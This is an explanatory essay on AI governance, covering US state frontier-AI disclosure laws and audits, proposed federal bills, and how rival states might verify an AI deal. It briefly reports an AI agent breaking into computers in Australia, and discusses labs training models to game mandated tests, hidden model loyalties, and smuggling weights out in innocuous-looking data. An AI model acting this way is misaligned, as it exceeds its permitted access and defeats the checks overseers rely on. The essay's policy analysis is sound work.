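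A dispute in February 2026 showed how hard it is to judge whether a company has kept its promises. According to *Fortune*, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cyber ability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model could also act independently for long periods, called the framework's wording ambiguous, and said it was confident it had complied. The accusation was possible only because the framework was public, which counts in favour of the law, but a company that writes its own rules also benefits when they are unclear.

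Starting in 2028, the Illinois audits could settle some of these arguments. The auditor will have to report whether the lab "substantially complied" with the law and explain any important deviation, but will not test whether the lab's models are safe. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, but the lab chooses and pays the auditor, and may forbid note-taking or require the auditor to do all the reading on its premises. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of candidates, since financial auditors may not understand AI safety and safety researchers may have no experience of formal audits.

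New York also considered audits, but MultiState reports that legislators removed them from an earlier version of the bill. The state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit in November 2026, which suggests that officials will at least review what the companies publish.

### Is disclosure enough?

These laws don't set a maximum level of risk. A lab could publish a finding that its model gives substantial help with biological weapons, describe a weak safeguard and release the model. If its framework allowed this and its statements were accurate, it would have complied. It could also weaken the framework first, as long as it published the new version with a justification within 30 days.

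California's lawmakers acknowledged in SB 53 that safety would also depend on developers "taking due care". An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required reasonable care, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compares SB 53 with ten principles for governing AI, finds only partial or vague agreement with them, and calls the law foundational but limited.

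Dario Amodei has moved in the same direction. In June 2025 he proposed a national transparency standard in *The New York Times*, and a year later he was arguing for binding tests. The main advantage of binding tests is that a lab has to fix or hold back a model that fails, whether or not customers and journalists react to a disclosure. Amodei is not neutral, since a large company can afford mandatory tests more easily than a small one, but the tests would also restrict Anthropic.

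A government that makes tests binding may choose the wrong ones. A limit on pre-training loss, for example, could have stopped a weaker OpenAI model and allowed a stronger one. A law is slower to correct than a company's policy, and labs may train their models to pass whatever test it names. Regulators would need to revise the tests often, which would require much of the information that disclosure laws are meant to provide.

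Many companies think the existing rules require too much. Meta refused to sign the EU Code in 2025, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it thought went far beyond the AI Act. The same year, OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules in place of the state's own. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork" of state laws. Companies also worry about exposing trade secrets, and that a report on a risk could become evidence in a lawsuit.

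The complaint about duplication is weaker than it sounds for these three states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common regulatory template, and Latham & Watkins advise that a company that already follows the California and New York laws will need only modest adjustments in Illinois before the audits begin. All three states also let officials accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting instead of their own. The trade-secret objection is stronger, but the redaction clauses largely address it and may let companies withhold too much. The fear of lawsuits is harder to address, because protecting companies from the consequences of what they disclose would also remove one reason for disclosure.

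Members of Congress have proposed going further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the labs and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties.

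Approval before release would come too late for the dangers METR described, unless the regulator could also examine models in internal use. The evaluators in the SAFE AI Act could do that, and no lab could end their access by cancelling a contract. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. The measures would also give the federal government permanent access to every leading lab's secrets. That would make the government's security, and its restraint in using what it learns, much more important.

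## Could rival states inspect each other's AI work and still guard their secrets?

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI development, each would want evidence that the other was complying. But the inspectors who gathered it would report to a rival government, unlike a US government evaluator inside an American lab.

### Why states seldom agree to limit weapons

An arms race costs both sides a great deal, so both could gain from a deal to limit it, yet such deals are rare. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states refuse inspections because inspectors could learn more than whether the state is complying. A visit to confirm that a military base holds no banned weapons may also show how to attack the base. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a state that meant to comply could let inspectors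 look wherever they liked if inspections carried no such risk.

A deal requires inspections that are thorough enough to deter cheating but do not reveal so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, no deal is possible.

Coe and Vaynman express the first condition in a formula. Leaving out a small discount for later rewards, a state has no reason to cheat if

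[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the value the deal creates compared with having no deal, which is the most a cheater could lose. *G* is the gain from succeeding rather than being caught and punished, and *k* is the programme's cost. The left side is the expected loss from discovery, since in the model everyone notices a successful programme at once. The right side is the expected gain from cheating.

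Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 60 and *k* is 1. If a secret programme has a 10% chance of success per period, inspectors need at least a 44% chance of detecting it. If it has a 15% chance of success, they need at least 76%. If any inspection with more than a 60% chance of detection would expose too many military secrets, a deal is possible in the first case but not in the second. This is discouraging for AI deals, because AI that speeds up its own development would make a secret programme more likely to succeed quickly.

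The negotiations over intermediate-range nuclear missiles show how better inspection methods can help rescue a deal. The missiles' launchers could move at night, so satellites could not track them reliably. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, but the Soviet Union refused. American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes.

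In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States proposed intrusive inspections at only one production site. It also devised a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type, without revealing the design of permitted missiles made there. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both sides now considered the inspections thorough enough and safe enough. The resulting treaty eliminated all their land-based missiles of this range.

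Mikhail Gorbachev came to power as the second round began and wanted better relations with the West, so the new inspections were probably not the only reason for the treaty. But the two sides were still arguing about inspections after they had agreed on which missiles to eliminate, which suggests the dispute could have stopped the deal.

### What an AI inspector would have to see

Some weapons are easy to count without inspectors. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build in the open where spies could see them. They did not limit military aircraft, partly because factories that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers. AI resembles both, because a satellite can find a large data centre but cannot show whether the chips inside are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a new model.

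*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes what governments would need to enforce a limit on the computing power used in a training run. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed an international agreement of this kind. States would move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that made the limit easier to evade. Each of these measures could expose information that inspectors did not come to check.

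| What inspectors must confirm | What they might need to see | What else they could learn |
|---|---|---|
| The state has no large stock of hidden chips | Sales records and suspicious sites, including military ones | Smuggling routes; what the military uses its computers for |
| New chips go only to monitored data centres | The few factories that make advanced chips | Manufacturing secrets |
| Nobody exceeds the training limit | Monitoring devices on the chips, or every program they run | Training methods and customers' data |
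| Nobody does forbidden research | Interviews with researchers; access to state programmes | Unpublished methods; intelligence and weapons projects |

The training limit has the best chance of being checked by something like the missile sensor. Barnett hopes for devices that could distinguish training from ordinary use without revealing much else. Secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs might help, although a state could tamper with equipment in its own buildings. If rivals did not trust the devices, they could demand to see every program. As a last resort, a state could switch off its chips and let foreign inspectors confirm that the chips had no power. That would reveal very little, but the state would lose the chips' economic benefits.

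Inspecting research is harder, but a training limit would not work for long without it. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations, a lab could match the result of a training run at that limit with about 10²⁵ operations after two years at the slow rate. At the fast rate it would need only about 3 × 10²², which far smaller clusters could handle. To prevent this, inspectors would have to know which research makes training more efficient, and labs guard that information closely.

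Military sites are a problem even for a state with no secret AI programme, because it has to let a rival look inside its bases to prove that it has none. A neutral body could inspect them instead and report only whether the state was complying. Coe and Vaynman think this could work in principle, but both sides would have to believe that nobody had infiltrated the inspectors. In Iraq in the 1990s, the CIA reportedly used United Nations weapons inspections to contact people plotting against Saddam Hussein. Iraq blocked access to Saddam's palaces and security services even after it had given up its banned weapons, and American officials took the obstruction as evidence that it still had them.

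Inspections would also have to start before anyone trained a model too dangerous to use. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it afterwards. Even if the owner deleted the weights in front of inspectors, they could not prove that no other copy existed.

### Four ways to handle AI research under a deal

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a transparency plan as part of *AI 2040*, its scenario for managing advanced AI. The plan assumes that the United States and China have agreed to limit AI development and can see enough of each other's computing to verify compliance without relying on trust. It also requires that people can keep using frontier models and that the models' weights are secure even against hostile states. The plan compares four regimes that could meet these requirements.

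| Regime | What leaves the research data centres | Who can judge a safety case | Share of algorithmic progress expected to leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost all methods, code and results | Anyone | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Reports approved by both governments, and researchers going home | People inside; outsiders as far as redactions allow | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | No research findings | Only researchers and auditors confined to the site | About 14% |
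| Shutdown | Nothing, because large-scale research stops | Nobody needs to, because there are no new models | No new progress to leak |

Under the first three regimes, labs also send finished weights to separate, guarded data centres that serve customers.

Under total research transparency, companies would still own the research data centres, but American and Chinese auditors would make sure that the companies recorded everything they did. Weights, some of the training data and a few other sensitive details would go into a database that no human could read directly. Everything else, including code and chains of thought, would go into a second database, and anyone could ask for material from it. Members of the public could also buy computing time to experiment on half-trained models, with the same access as a lab's own researchers.

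To protect the weights, the plan would limit the data leaving these centres to about one megabyte a second. People would bid for this capacity, and everything that left would also go into a public archive. The limit would only slow a theft, so somebody would still have to notice the weights in the archive, and a thief could try to hide pieces of them in innocent-looking material.

Filtered transparency would keep the research behind a physical boundary, with auditors from both countries inside. Most leaks would probably come from researchers who remembered a method and described it after leaving. To prevent this, algorithmic security would keep researchers and auditors on site and cut off their outside communication. But the public and both governments would have to trust the few people inside, because nobody else could check a safety case. A shutdown would require physical inspections and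 declarations of computing power, but not access to anyone's algorithms.

The AI Futures Project calls its leak figures very rough and says its staff are not security experts. Its figure for total transparency is below 100% because some progress comes from large datasets, which could stay private. Its figure for filtered transparency is high because the group expects people to carry many ideas out in their heads.

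### The case for publishing the research and guarding the weights

The AI Futures Project prefers total research transparency because it fears bad regulation more than covert projects. Officials would have to decide which abilities are too dangerous and which training methods to allow. If the research were secret, the only experts with current knowledge would work for the companies being regulated. Letting rival labs check each other would help, since each would gladly report another's recklessness, but all of them might oppose rules that slowed the whole industry. If the evidence were public, independent researchers could challenge a safety case and judges could see whether a regulator was treating a company fairly.

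Publication would also make it harder for a company or government to give a model hidden loyalties, because others could inspect the training records. It would also weaken the incentive to race. A lab might now develop a model whose reasoning people cannot read, just because it fears a competitor will do so first. If all research were public, the lab would see any serious attempt by a competitor and would gain little from a method that everyone could copy.

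The proposal would also ease the conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe, because a foreign inspector cannot steal a method that is already public. Military secrets and model weights would still need protection. The plan would keep the weights secret because a leak would greatly speed up covert projects and make misuse easier, and outsiders can still examine a model without having a copy.

The plan allows for many algorithms leaking, and its main safeguard is the deal's limit on how many new ones labs develop. It therefore doesn't justify a lab publishing its training methods today, when no deal limits how fast anyone can use them.

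### What could make secrecy the better choice

The strength of the case depends on how much a covert project could do with the leaks. Suppose the project has a hundredth of the computing power it needs to train a dangerous model and makes no discoveries of its own. Suppose also that official research cuts that requirement by two-thirds each year, and that the project benefits in proportion to the share that leaks. It would reach its goal after about 6 years under total transparency, 9 years under filtered transparency and 30 years under algorithmic security. If it started with a tenth of the computing power it needed, it would take half as long in each case.

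On these assumptions, filtering the research adds only about three years, which may not be worth the loss of public scrutiny. Algorithmic security adds much more, but only if the 14% estimate is right. If 40% leaked despite the confinement, the hidden project would need about 10 years instead of 30. Keeping researchers on site for years would be difficult, and even a few who left could reveal a great deal.

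The estimates also leave out distillation, which total transparency would make easier by releasing chains of thought. If each reasoning trace were 20 kilobytes, 10,000 of them could be sent within the plan's data limit in less than four minutes. A covert project could then train on them and gain abilities as well as methods.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that publication could discourage labs from looking for bad behaviour in their models. It also expects opposition from two groups that would have to accept the plan. The leading companies would lose much of their advantage, and large parts of the US executive branch would not want to help a rival.

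Tighter secrecy would become the better choice if inspectors found that a state had hidden many chips, or if the deal failed to slow algorithmic progress. Evidence that a small group of auditors could judge safety cases reliably would also weaken the argument for publication. A shutdown would make more sense if researchers could not produce a convincing safety case for any further training, or if the two countries could agree to check that chips were idle but not to share research.

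### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments are far from accepting any of these regimes. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) traces their discussions to a 2023 meeting in Woodside, California. At talks in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, thought they saw any American proposal for limits as a trap. Later that year, the two countries still agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model helped revive the talks in 2026.

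In September, after Xi Jinping visited Washington, the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which match closely except that the American one uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Neither quoted passage mentions inspections or limits on training.

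The channel could be useful if an AI agent from one country broke into computers in the other, as OpenAI's agent did in Australia. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks it is unclear how either government would convince the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A phone call might not be enough, and the country whose agent broke in might have to share the agent's instructions and records, which could also reveal what the model can do and how the lab tests it.

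Both governments would also have to learn of an incident before they could report it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says each country first needs a system that makes major AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on which incidents to share. The United States has no federal law requiring such reports, and the state laws would miss many break-ins that injure nobody.

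Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control. The next day Trump announced that the two countries would have "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody had explained what these would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

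US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance. To check compliance, inspectors would have to examine the software and procedures that armed forces use to choose targets and launch attacks. These are among a military's most important secrets, and the military could change the software after the inspectors left.

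A limit on training would require the wider inspections Barnett describes. Existing disputes would make even the first step difficult. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, and China objected. If China now declared all its advanced chips, the list could help the United States find smugglers and enforce its export controls.

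Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They could do that without opening their data centres to each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to The Standard's *Pyongyang's Beijing pivot* (2026).

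If rival states did negotiate an inspection deal, they might begin with civilian data centres. Coe and Vaynman point out that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. This protected Iran's other military secrets but left part of its nuclear work unchecked. A similar AI deal could limit commercial labs while leaving each government free to train models on its own military chips.
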